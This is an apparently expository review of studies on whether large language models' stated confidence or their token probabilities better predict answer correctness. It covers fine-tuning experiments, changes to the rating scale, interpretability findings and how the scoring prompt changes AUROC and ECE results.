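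The same test shows how much information the written number left out. The entropy of the model's first-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.701, and linear probes on its activations scored between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on the layer and token. The probabilities the model assigns to possible confidence numbers may also hold some information, since it may write "95" once with nearly all the probability on that number and again with much of it on lower numbers. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses this whole distribution, rather than just the written number, to train a model to state its confidence.

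### Teaching Gemma 3 4B to give low confidence

Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state more informative confidence scores, and registered the hypotheses and the stopping rule before collecting data. The model answered each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The number of correct answers set the target confidence for each question, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Cacioli then trained the model to write its most common answer followed by the target confidence.

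The paper calls this target self-consistency and says that it comes from the model's own samples rather than from an outside judge of correctness, but counting the correct samples requires an answer key. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses the share of ten samples that match the most common answer, which requires no key. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, that share is 100%, while Cacioli's count is zero.

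The registered plan kept only the questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. This removed 893 of the 2,000 questions. Of the remaining 1,107, at least 87% had a target confidence of 95%, because the model had got them right all ten times. The model could therefore do well in training by writing "95" after every answer, which is roughly what it did.

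After the failure, Cacioli put all 2,000 questions back and retrained the model. Cacioli also trained a control model on the same answers, with the confidence targets shuffled among the questions. These are the results on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions.

| Version of Gemma 3 4B | AUROC of verbalised confidence | Accuracy | Answers with confidence of 95 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.554 | 57.2% | 97.7% |
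| Registered plan | 0.509 | 49.6% | 98.4% |
| All questions | 0.774 | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| All questions, shuffled targets | 0.501 | not reported | not reported |

When the targets were shuffled across questions, the model learned the format but its AUROC stayed at chance, so the gain came from pairing each question with its own target. A small model trained on marked questions can therefore learn to write a number that predicts correctness on new questions of the same kind.

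The new confidence has only two levels, and both are far too extreme. The model wrote "5" after 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right, and "95" after 498, of which 77.1% were right. The training data probably explains this, because the model had answered 85% of the questions either right every time or wrong every time. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) instead trains reasoning models on the output of a calibrated probe, which can take any value between 0 and 1.

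The improvement after training may mean that the model learned which trivia questions are hard, as P(IK) predictors can, rather than that it became better at judging its own knowledge. Its answers also changed, so the AUROCs before and after training are computed on different sets of right and wrong answers. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) warns that training on wrong answers can lower accuracy, but here accuracy fell just as far when the training data contained only right answers. Cacioli describes the result as exploratory. It comes from one model and one training run, and Cacioli changed the plan after seeing the first result.

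The paper also compares the trained model with the ten-sample count, which had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new questions, and concludes that training recovered about 77.5% of that signal. This comparison has little meaning because the count is calculated from the same answer key used to grade the answers. A user could not calculate it for a question whose answer is unknown.

On MMLU, which was not in the training data, the AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy from 54.2% to 77.4%. Training on 2,000 trivia questions is unlikely to have taught the model that much about 57 academic subjects. The trained model also wrote its answers in a new format, and Cacioli used a different program to read each version's answers. The control does not show what caused the gains, because only 66 of its 498 answers were readable.

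### Changing the response scale

Changing the scale is another way to get more varied numbers. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six large models on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and added Llama 3 8B for one comparison. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each of the six used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common numbers made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its ratings. Large models' ratings therefore cluster too, although the six had much higher AUROCs, from 0.74 to 0.88.

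Dai and Wang report meta-d′ for every scale. They define it as the d′ formula applied to the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers with confidence above a cut-off. Their measure is closer to Park and colleagues' than to the two-choice version described above.

| Model | Meta-d′, 0–5 | Meta-d′, 0–20 | Meta-d′, 0–100 | Meta-d′, 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.68 | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
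| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.30 | 1.52 | 1.42 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.22 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.22 | 1.48 | 1.40 | not tested |

The scale from 0 to 20 gave the highest value for all seven models, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in the six models with reported accuracy. On MMLU, GPT-5.2's ratings were also more spread out on this scale, with an entropy of 2.85 bits instead of 1.48, so fewer answers would have been tied. The gain is small, though. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows normal curves of equal width, Llama 3 8B's improvement from 1.40 to 1.48 corresponds to a rise in AUROC from about 0.84 to 0.85.

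The large drop on the scale from 60 to 100 is harder to interpret. Dai and Wang convert each rating to a value between 0 and 1 and apply cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.95. On this scale, a rating of 90 becomes 0.75 rather than 0.90, and a rating of 95 becomes 0.875 rather than 0.95. If a model kept writing 90 and 95, both ratings would fall below both cut-offs, and meta-d′ would no longer reflect any difference between them. AUROC would be unchanged, but Dai and Wang report it only for the scale from 0 to 100.

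The models largely kept to their usual rating patterns. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 58% and 68% of the ratings were multiples of five, although only 7 of the 36 available numbers are. Up to 21% of ratings fell well outside the permitted range.

Dai and Wang's results for Llama 3 8B are hard to reconcile with Cacioli's saturation study. Their meta-d′ of 1.40 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.84, but none of the seven models Cacioli tested, including Llama 3 8B, exceeded 0.683. The two studies used different datasets and asked for confidence differently. Dai and Wang told the model that 0 meant no confidence at all and 100 meant absolute certainty, while Cacioli asked only for a percentage. Neither study tested the other's prompt on its own questions.

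## Verbalised confidence against token probability: comparisons that disagreed

In the small open models of 2026, token probabilities predicted correctness better than verbalised confidence. In some earlier studies verbalised confidence did better, and in others a third signal, agreement among repeated answers, did best. The studies used different models, some measured calibration while others measured ranking, and not all used the model's actual token probabilities.

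### GPT-3 trained on arithmetic

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to answer elementary mathematics problems and state its confidence in each answer in writing. GPT-3's abilities in mathematics differ greatly from people's, so it could not do well by imitating how people express uncertainty. Its confidence was reasonably well calibrated on the kinds of problem in its training data and moderately well on new kinds.

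They also trained GPT-3 to express uncertainty through its token probabilities, and this calibration carried over to new kinds of problem too. The written confidence did not just repeat the information in the answer's token probabilities, and features such as the size of the numbers could not explain it. But GPT-3 was trained to produce both signals, so the study doesn't show how well a model does when it is asked for its confidence without that training.

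### Five chat models in 2023

Tian and colleagues asked models to state their confidence. In one of their prompts, they asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and counted the guess with the highest stated probability as the answer. The table compares the expected calibration error (ECE) of that probability with the ECE of what they call the conditional probability, which is the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer.

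| Model | TriviaQA, sampled | TriviaQA, verbalised | SciQ, sampled | SciQ, verbalised | TruthfulQA, sampled | TruthfulQA, verbalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.054 | 0.256 | 0.065 | 0.451 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.041 | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.445 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.216 | 0.151 | 0.432 | 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.409 | 0.274 |
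| Llama 2 70B, chat | 0.151 | 0.069 | 0.266 | 0.105 | 0.405 | 0.231 |

Verbalised confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than token probability in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and in 12 of 15 when the model was prompted for only one guess.

The result for ranking is much weaker. The AUC of accuracy against coverage was higher for verbalised confidence in only 8 of the 15 comparisons. For Claude 1 it was lower on all three datasets. For Llama 2 it fell from 0.865 to 0.816 on TriviaQA and from 0.707 to 0.648 on SciQ, and rose from 0.407 to 0.465 on TruthfulQA. (This AUC also depends on accuracy, and the two methods can pick different answers.)

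Asking for more guesses mostly changed the level of the confidences. The idea comes from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternative answers. For GPT-3.5 on SciQ, going from one guess to four cut the ECE from 0.234 to 0.065, but the AUC only rose from 0.744 to 0.763. Step-by-step reasoning made little difference. When prompts asked for the answer first and then the confidence, GPT-3.5's ECE on SciQ was 0.323 with reasoning and 0.340 without.

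Tian and colleagues compared verbalised confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers, not with token probabilities, even for Llama 2, whose token probabilities are available. Ten samples can only give confidences in steps of 0.1, whereas token probabilities can distinguish an answer at 0.85 from one at 0.999. The study is good evidence that verbalised confidence can be better calibrated than agreement among ten samples, but only indirect evidence about token probabilities.

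### Agreement among samples

Xiong, Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4, Llama 2 chat and other models in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023). They found that verbalised confidence was too high and suggested that the models might be imitating the way people express confidence. More capable models were better calibrated and better at predicting their own failures. Kim and Kang summarise the comparison as showing that agreement among sampled answers performed better than verbalised confidence, which looks like the reverse of the 2023 result. But Xiong and colleagues also found that no technique consistently outperformed the others.

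"Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?" describes the advantage of methods with access to the model's internals as narrow, giving as an example an AUROC of 0.605 with access and 0.522 without. Guessing would score 0.5, so the better method was weak and the other close to useless, but the difference is still meaningful for anyone choosing between them.

### "Certain" or "uncertain"

In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) used real token probabilities, scoring each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens. They told four chat models to answer in one or a few words and add "certain" or "uncertain". The questions came from Natural Questions and from two sets about celebrities, Parent ("Who is A's mother?") and Child ("Name a child of B"). Child questions are harder because text about famous people mentions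 their parents more often than text about the parents mentions their children. Llama 2 and Mistral often refused questions containing names, so they tested only the two OpenAI models on the celebrity sets.

Their main measure, alignment, is the share of answers that are either "certain" and right or "uncertain" and wrong. To turn the token score into a verdict of "certain" or "uncertain", they chose the cut-off that gave the best alignment on a fifth of each dataset. They did not tune the verbalised verdict in this way. Token scores had higher alignment in every test, by a larger margin on Child than on Parent. From this they concluded that token probabilities are especially useful for less common questions.

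This conclusion depends heavily on how often the models were wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 13.2% of the Child questions right, so labelling every answer "uncertain" would have given an alignment of 86.8%. The tuned token score reached 88.2%, which is 1.4 percentage points higher.

AUROC avoids this problem, and the published figures are enough to estimate it. Ni and colleagues report Spearman correlations, which use the ranks of the values instead of the values themselves. For a score with few ties and an accuracy of $p$, the Spearman correlation with correctness is

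$$\rho=\sqrt{12\,p(1-p)}\,\bigl(\text{AUROC}-\tfrac12\bigr)$$

For a two-level signal such as "certain" or "uncertain", AUROC is (1 + hit rate − false alarm rate) / 2. The last two columns use these formulas.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Alignment, token score | Alignment, verbalised | Best alignment with one fixed verdict | AUROC, token score (estimate) | AUROC, verbalised (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
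| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 29.6% | 72.5% | 45.1% | 70.4% | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 29.9% | 71.9% | 62.6% | 70.2% | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, Natural Questions | 40.2% | 65.5% | 51.8% | 59.8% | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, Parent | 54.8% | 68.5% | 64.2% | 54.8% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, Child | 15.4% | 85.9% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Natural Questions | 42.3% | 67.4% | 52.5% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.57 |
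| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Parent | 57.8% | 76.7% | 62.0% | 57.8% | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Child | 13.2% | 88.2% | 68.0% | 86.8% | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Token scores ranked answers better than verbalised confidence in seven of the eight tests and tied with it in the other, on Mistral. Their lead was smaller on the less common questions, falling from about 0.13 to 0.03 for GPT-3.5 Instruct and from 0.26 to 0.07 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Verbalised confidence had worse alignment on Child mainly because the models wrote "certain" too often, so their stated confidence was too high overall. The verbal scale also had only two values, and a finer one might have ranked the answers better.

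The Child labels may also be faulty. A parent can have several children, and if the dataset lists only the celebrity, a model that correctly names a sibling is marked wrong.

### Two comparisons from 2026

The choice of measure can also reverse the result for a newer model. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, tested Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks: two on the sentiment of sentences, one on product searches and one on the topics of questions. They also computed AUARC, the area under a curve that shows the accuracy of the remaining answers as the user rejects more of the least confident ones.

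| Signal | AUROC | ECE | AUARC, straight lines between cut-offs | AUARC, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the label | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Agreement among four samples | 0.573 | 0.296 | 0.808 | 0.683 |

Verbalised confidence does best on AUROC and ECE, and token probability does best on the stepwise AUARC. The two AUARC columns differ because verbalised confidence and agreement among samples take so few values. On one sentiment dataset, Qwen3 gave only eight different confidences, and more than half of its answers got 95%. Rejecting 23.6% of the answers gave an accuracy of 97.9%, and the next available cut-off rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%. Linear interpolation between these points assumes cut-offs that a user can't choose. Agreement ranks first on the interpolated AUARC but last on the stepwise one.

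Merdjanovska and colleagues also combined the two signals. Instead of reading the written number, they calculated its expected value from the token probabilities of its digits:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\,P(\text{tens digit}=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,P(\text{units digit}=d)$$

If the model writes "95" after giving the tens digit a 0.6 probability of being 9 and a 0.4 probability of being 8, and is sure of the 5, the expected value is 91. This calculation treats the digits as independent, which is an approximation. Using the expected value instead of the written number raised the stepwise AUARC from 0.713 to 0.736, but the AUROC only from 0.661 to 0.670. The finer scale gives users more cut-offs to choose from but ranks the answers only slightly better.

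On trivia, token probabilities predicted correctness better than verbalised confidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA and found an AUROC of 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer and 0.71 for confidence expressed in words. This gap of 0.04 is much smaller than the gap of 0.15 that Cacioli found between first-token entropy and verbalised confidence in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Model size may not be the only reason, because the prompts also differed.

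### Whether the two signals agree with each other

Two signals can both predict correctness and still be only weakly correlated with each other. If each has a correlation of 0.4 with correctness, their correlation with each other can be anything from −0.68 to 1. If they are related only through correctness, that correlation is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Two signals can also be perfectly correlated with each other when neither predicts correctness.

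Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, used Spearman correlation to measure how closely verbalised confidence agreed with token probability on multiple-choice questions. For token probability, they divided the probability of the chosen letter by the total for all the options. They then showed the model the question, the options and the answer, which they attributed to a language model, and asked for a rating on a six-step scale from "very certain" to "very uncertain".

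| Dataset | GPT-4 | GPT-3, text-davinci-003 | GPT-3, text-davinci-002 | GPT-3, text-davinci-001 | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.01 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| QASC | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.16 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| RiddleSense | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ARC | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

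The agreement is moderate for GPT-4 and absent in the weakest models. The two models that Kumar and colleagues class as RLHF variants, GPT-4 and text-davinci-003, have the highest values, but they are also the most capable, and a model that can't follow the rating instructions will produce ratings unrelated to its token probabilities. The paper marks every value as significant at $p<0.01$, which can't be right for the values near zero, since a correlation of 0.01 would need about 66,000 questions to reach that level.

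Verbalised confidence and token probability can disagree for a good reason. When asked "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?", GPT-4 chose "school" with a probability of 0.99 but gave it a confidence rating equivalent to only 0.20. "School" is clearly the best of the options, which is what the token probability measures. That does not make the answer true, because a language model has no friend from kindergarten.

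Newer small models show similar correlations. Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Confidence Alignment*, found correlations of 0.30 to 0.41 for Gemma 2 9B on four multiple-choice datasets, 0.17 to 0.20 for Mistral 7B and 0.17 to 0.46 for Llama 3.2 3B. They then trained each model to prefer replies whose written confidence matched the token probability. The average correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.42 for Gemma, but fell from 0.19 to 0.13 for Mistral and from 0.28 to 0.23 for Llama. Gemma's gain may be partly due to its confidences clustering more tightly, since its written confidence and token probability were both mostly between 90% and 100% before training.

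### Why averaging within bins raises a correlation

Ni and colleagues computed the correlation between the signals in two ways. The plain version treats each answer as a separate data point. For the binned version, they sorted the answers by token score, split them into ten equal groups, averaged both signals within each group and correlated the ten pairs of averages.

| Model and dataset | Spearman, all answers | Spearman, ten bins |
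|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, Natural Questions | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, Parent | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, Child | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Natural Questions | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Parent | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Child | 0.28 | 0.48 |

Averaging removes most of the disagreement on individual answers. Put both signals on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose they have a linear relation with correlation $r$. The verbalised confidence is then $v=rt+e$, where $t$ is the token score and $e$ is everything else, with variance $1-r^2$. Averaging $m$ answers divides the variance of $e$ by $m$. It hardly reduces the variance of $t$, because the answers in each group already have similar token scores. The correlation between the averages is therefore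 about

$$r_{\text{bin}}\approx\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+(1-r^2)/m}}$$

The Parent set has 1,513 questions. Four fifths of them were used for testing, which gives about 121 per bin. With $r=0.20$, the formula gives 0.91, close to the 0.88 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten times as many questions would give 0.99 with no change in the model. Any positive correlation approaches 1 as the number of questions per bin grows, so the binned correlation mainly indicates that a trend exists.

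The formula fails in two cases. It predicts 0.82 for GPT-3.5 Instruct on Parent and 0.95 for GPT-3.5 Turbo on Child. Verbalised confidence may not rise steadily with the token score in these cases, or the mismatch may be due to chance. With only ten points, a rank correlation below about 0.65 isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

Correlations with correctness also rise when answers are grouped into bins. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on Natural Questions, the token score's correlation was 1.00 over ten bins but 0.35 over all the individual answers, which is the relevant figure for deciding whether to trust a single answer.

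The two signals also have more in common than their link to correctness. For this model and dataset, their plain correlations with correctness were 0.35 and 0.19. If correctness were the only link between the signals, their correlation with each other would be about 0.07, but it was 0.22. Perhaps both rise when a topic is familiar, even if the answer is wrong.

### Confidence in single words of a translation

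Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, found little or no correlation in translation. Two open models, Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B, had translated from English into Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, and human annotators had marked the errors. The researchers then asked each model, in five different ways, how confident it was in parts of its own translation, without saying whose translation it was.

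Of the five methods, asking for a confidence number for each word matched the token probabilities best. Its average Spearman correlation was 0.13 for Aya and 0.16 for Llama, and the correlation did not exceed 0.18 in any language. The averages for the other four methods ranged from −0.07 to 0.12. These correlations are probably lower than correlations over whole answers would be, because they were measured on single tokens and all the tokens of a word received the same written confidence.

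Yet the two kinds of signal were about equally poor at finding errors. Marashian and colleagues measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged tokens that are errors with the share of errors flagged. For Aya, the confidence number the model gave each word had an average F1 of 0.13, and token probability had 0.12. For Llama, the averages were 0.16 and 0.12. Because the two signals score similarly but hardly agree, they must often flag different tokens, so combining them might find more errors than using either alone.

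Wording affects token scores especially strongly in translation, because a sentence usually has several correct versions. If two synonyms each get a probability of 0.48 (an invented figure), either one has a low token score although both are right. When asked about the word it chose, the model could reasonably write 95%, because it no longer has to choose between the synonyms. But the written figure is also generated text, and some numbers can appear much more often than others. Almost 97% of Aya's confidences for words were multiples of 0.2.

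### How a model computes its written confidence

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated where verbalised confidence comes from. A model might work out its confidence only when it reaches the request for a rating, or it might evaluate the answer as soon as it has written it, store the result and retrieve it later.

Their main experiments on Gemma 3 27B suggest that the model stores its confidence at the line break right after the answer, before it has read any request for a rating. When the researchers pushed the activations there towards high or low confidence, the later rating moved the same way. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, just before the model writes its rating, the effect peaked in layers 30 to 35. Pushing the activations one token after the line break had no effect.

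They also swapped activations between questions. Replacing the line-break activations of a high-confidence answer with those of a low-confidence answer lowered the model's confidence rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. Activations from another high-confidence answer had no such effect. This makes it unlikely that the line break only stores the content of the answer.

A third test blocked information from flowing between certain tokens. Preventing the final colon from drawing directly on the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking the colon's access to the line break changed about 21%. The prompt was short, so few other tokens could carry the information, yet most ratings still did not change. The stored value is therefore probably not the only source, and the researchers call it only the dominant pathway.

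In these experiments, interventions at the position that produces the answer's first token had no effect on verbalised confidence. Six measures based on the answer's log-probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in this rating, while activations at the line break explained 38%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because activations contain many more numbers to predict from. Still, Kumaran and colleagues have good grounds to conclude that the rating is a separate evaluation of the answer and not a readout of its token probabilities. They call this evaluation richer, but in their test it predicted correctness slightly less well than the average log-probability.

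Cacioli cites related work by Miao and Ungar (2026), who found one direction in a model's activations for calibration and another, at right angles to it, for verbalised confidence. The activations could therefore contain useful information about the model's accuracy that is not reflected in the number it writes.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They studied Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on three sets of factual questions. When a model gave a wrong answer with high confidence, they replaced the answer with the right one and had the model rate its confidence again. In some cases the rating fell sharply, so the model had stated more confidence in its own wrong answer than in the right one. They used these cases to trace which components raised the rating.

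The components were mostly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across datasets. Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections in each model eliminated 74 to 79% of the models' bias towards high numbers over low ones. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, adjusting ten components reduced Qwen's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111, and replacing the components' activations with fixed averages reduced Llama's from 0.570 to 0.018.

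Llama may have reached this low ECE without getting better at recognising its mistakes. Its Brier score after the change was 0.161, about the same as that of a model that is right 20% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 20%. A gentler adjustment gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146), so its confidences probably still separated some right answers from wrong ones.

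## One set of answers scored in three prompts

Earlier studies disagreed about whether verbalised confidence or token probability better predicts correctness, but they used different models, questions and prompts, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Kim and Kang removed most of these differences. They kept each answer, its verbalised confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed the text before the answer when they measured its token probabilities. Changing this text often changed which signal appeared to predict correctness better.

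The study tested five open chat models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 8B. The questions came from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four MMLU subjects. SciQ and MMLU normally come with answer options, but here the models had to write their own answers. Each of the 20 pairings of a model with a dataset is one setting, with 734 to 1,155 answers. The prompt, taken from Tian and colleagues, asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The models answered by greedy decoding.

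### Three places to read a token score

A model assigns a probability to any text, including text it would not have written. To score an answer in a new prompt, a program gives the model the prompt followed by the answer and records the probability the model assigns to each answer token. Kim and Kang took the geometric mean of these probabilities for each of three prompts.

| Context | User's message | Start of the model's reply | Mean token score | ECE | AUROC |
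|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | The question, then "Answer:" | The answer | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| "Answer:" in the reply | The question | "Answer:", then the answer | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Generating prompt | The request for a guess and a probability, with the question | "Guess:", then the answer | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The models produced all the answers in the third context. Verbalised confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702 and an ECE of 0.433. Both figures are the same for all three contexts because the researchers held verbalised confidence fixed, so they aren't evidence that it is stable when the prompt changes.

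When the answers were scored after the bare question, the token score ranked them much worse than verbalised confidence did. When they were scored in the prompt that generated them, the token score's AUROC rose in all 20 settings, and on average it ranked them better than verbalised confidence did. The difference in AUROC between the two signals changed by 0.189 on average, more than its average size of 0.145 with the bare question. The difference in ECE changed by 0.287, compared with a difference of 0.304 with the bare question.

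The better signal changed with the context in 8 of the 20 settings on AUROC and in 8 on ECE. These counts include only settings where the 95% intervals supported a different winner in each context. Without that requirement, the AUROC count would have been 13.

The average ECE hardly changed, but ECE in individual settings changed a lot. The token score was usually too low after the bare question and always too high in the generating prompt. An average score of 0.15 is closer to the accuracy of a model that is right 30% of the time, while an average of 0.73 is closer to that of a model that is right 70% of the time. The generating prompt therefore gave the lower ECE in 8 of the 10 settings with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those below it.

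### Why rescaling can't explain the rise in AUROC

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The token scores were almost five times as high in the generating prompt, but multiplying every score by five would have left AUROC unchanged. For AUROC to rise, the prompt must have raised the scores of some answers by more than others, which changed their order. In an invented example, a right answer scores 0.10 and a wrong one 0.20 after the bare question, but they score 0.90 and 0.70 in the generating prompt, so the right answer now ranks higher.

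Kim and Kang also recalibrated the token scores separately in each context, using isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases. The Brier score was still better (lower) in the generating prompt, at 0.170 against 0.196. A curve fitted in one context worked badly in the other. Applying the generating prompt's curve to the bare-question scores raised their Brier score by 0.124, and applying the bare-question curve to the generating prompt's scores raised theirs by 0.149. A confidence cut-off has the same problem, so it is safer to choose it in the prompt where it will be applied.

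### What in the prompt made the difference

The contexts differ in several ways, so Kim and Kang added the parts of the generating prompt one at a time. They started with the answer-only instruction, which is to give a guess that is as short as possible and not a complete sentence. They then added the rest of the answer format, and finally the request for a probability.

| User's message | AUROC, reply starts with "Answer:" | AUROC, reply starts with "Guess:" | Mean token score, "Guess:" |
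|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.229 |
| With the answer-only instruction | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.582 |
| With the full prompt except the probability request | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.663 |
| With the full prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.732 |

The instruction to give a short answer made the largest difference. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the model's reply only lowered AUROC from 0.568 to 0.549. When the prompt used "Guess:", asking for a probability raised the token scores but hardly affected their ranking. The same request lowered AUROC by 0.033 when the prompt used "Answer:", so the effect of each change depends on the rest of the prompt.

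A likely explanation is that chat models tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence. The probability that a reply starts with "Paris" is then low even when the model consistently answers Paris, because the reply could also start with "The capital". The token score therefore partly measures phrasing. An instruction to be brief removes much of the uncertainty about phrasing, so the score depends more on the choice between answers.

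This also limits the main result. Moving from the answer-only instruction to the generating prompt changed the difference between the signals by only 0.050 in AUROC and 0.113 in ECE, and no flip was statistically clear. Most of the effect therefore comes from scoring short answers with only the bare question as the prompt, which is a poor way to measure confidence.

It is unclear how many published comparisons have this problem. Kim and Kang reviewed fifteen methods from twelve studies. The studies stated the scoring context for eleven of these methods. Six used a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and five used one that did. Some of the six prompts may still have asked for a short answer.

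The comparison may also favor the prompt that generated the answers, because the model chose them there. To check this, the researchers collected a second set of answers using the answer-only instruction. The token score's AUROC on this set was 0.573 after the bare question, 0.730 in the original confidence prompt and 0.775 in the answer-only prompt that produced the answers. Scoring answers in their own prompt seems to help slightly, but the bare question does much worse than the confidence prompt even though neither produced these answers.

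Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, found token scores much more stable. They tested eleven models with ten differently worded prompts and compared confidence only across answers with the same meaning. The standard deviation of the token score across prompts averaged about 0.06 on SciQ and about 0.05 on PopQA. But all ten prompts asked for a concise answer. Together, the two studies suggest that rewording an instruction matters much less than leaving it out, although Xia and colleagues measured changes in the scores, not in how well the scores ranked answers.

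### Larger models, base models and lettered options

The effect was at least as large in larger models as in the smaller ones. For Qwen2.5 with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and Ministral 3 with 14 billion, AUROC rose in the generating prompt on every dataset, and the average change was between 0.202 and 0.295.

In base models, the average change in the AUROC difference was 0.137, and its direction was inconsistent. The token score's AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings. The effect was weaker than in chat models, as expected if it comes mainly from their conversational style. However, base models often didn't follow the requested format, and only 12% of Ministral's answers and 16% of Llama's were usable, so the comparison is weak.

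The effect was also small with lettered options. On SciQ and MMLU, the AUROC difference changed by 0.043 on average, and changing the prompt never changed which signal was better. ECE changed by 0.071 on average, or 0.027 without Qwen3.5 9B, which was much more sensitive to the prompt than the other models. Even the simpler prompt required a reply of only a letter, which left little room for differences in style. Plaut and colleagues similarly found that the wording of their multiple-choice prompts made no significant difference.

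### The grading rule and ECE

Kim and Kang's default grading rule accepts an answer if it contains the reference answer or the reference answer contains it. They compared this rule with exact match, leaving out TruthfulQA, where exact match marked over 95% of answers wrong. On the other three datasets, average accuracy was 49.3% under the default rule and 38.7% under exact match.

With the bare question, this changed the ECE difference between the signals by 0.181, always in favour of the token score. In the generating prompt, the change was only 0.005. To see why in a simplified case, suppose verbalised confidence is always 0.85, and the token score is always 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 in the generating prompt. Each signal's ECE is then its distance from the accuracy.

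| Accuracy | ECE, verbalised | ECE, token score after the bare question | ECE, token score in the generating prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 39% | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

After the bare question, the token score is below the accuracy and verbalised confidence is above it. Stricter grading lowers the accuracy, bringing it closer to the token score and further from verbalised confidence, so the token score's lead on ECE grows from 0.02 to 0.22. In the generating prompt, both values are above the accuracy, so stricter grading increases both errors by the same amount and the lead stays at 0.12. Changing the grader could therefore change which signal appears better on ECE, even though the signals themselves stay the same.

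AUROC was less sensitive to the grading method in this test. Grading by exact match changed the AUROC difference by 0.033 after the bare question and by 0.027 in the generating prompt. Random grading errors mainly pull AUROC towards 0.5, but errors related to the confidence score can raise one signal's AUROC relative to another's.

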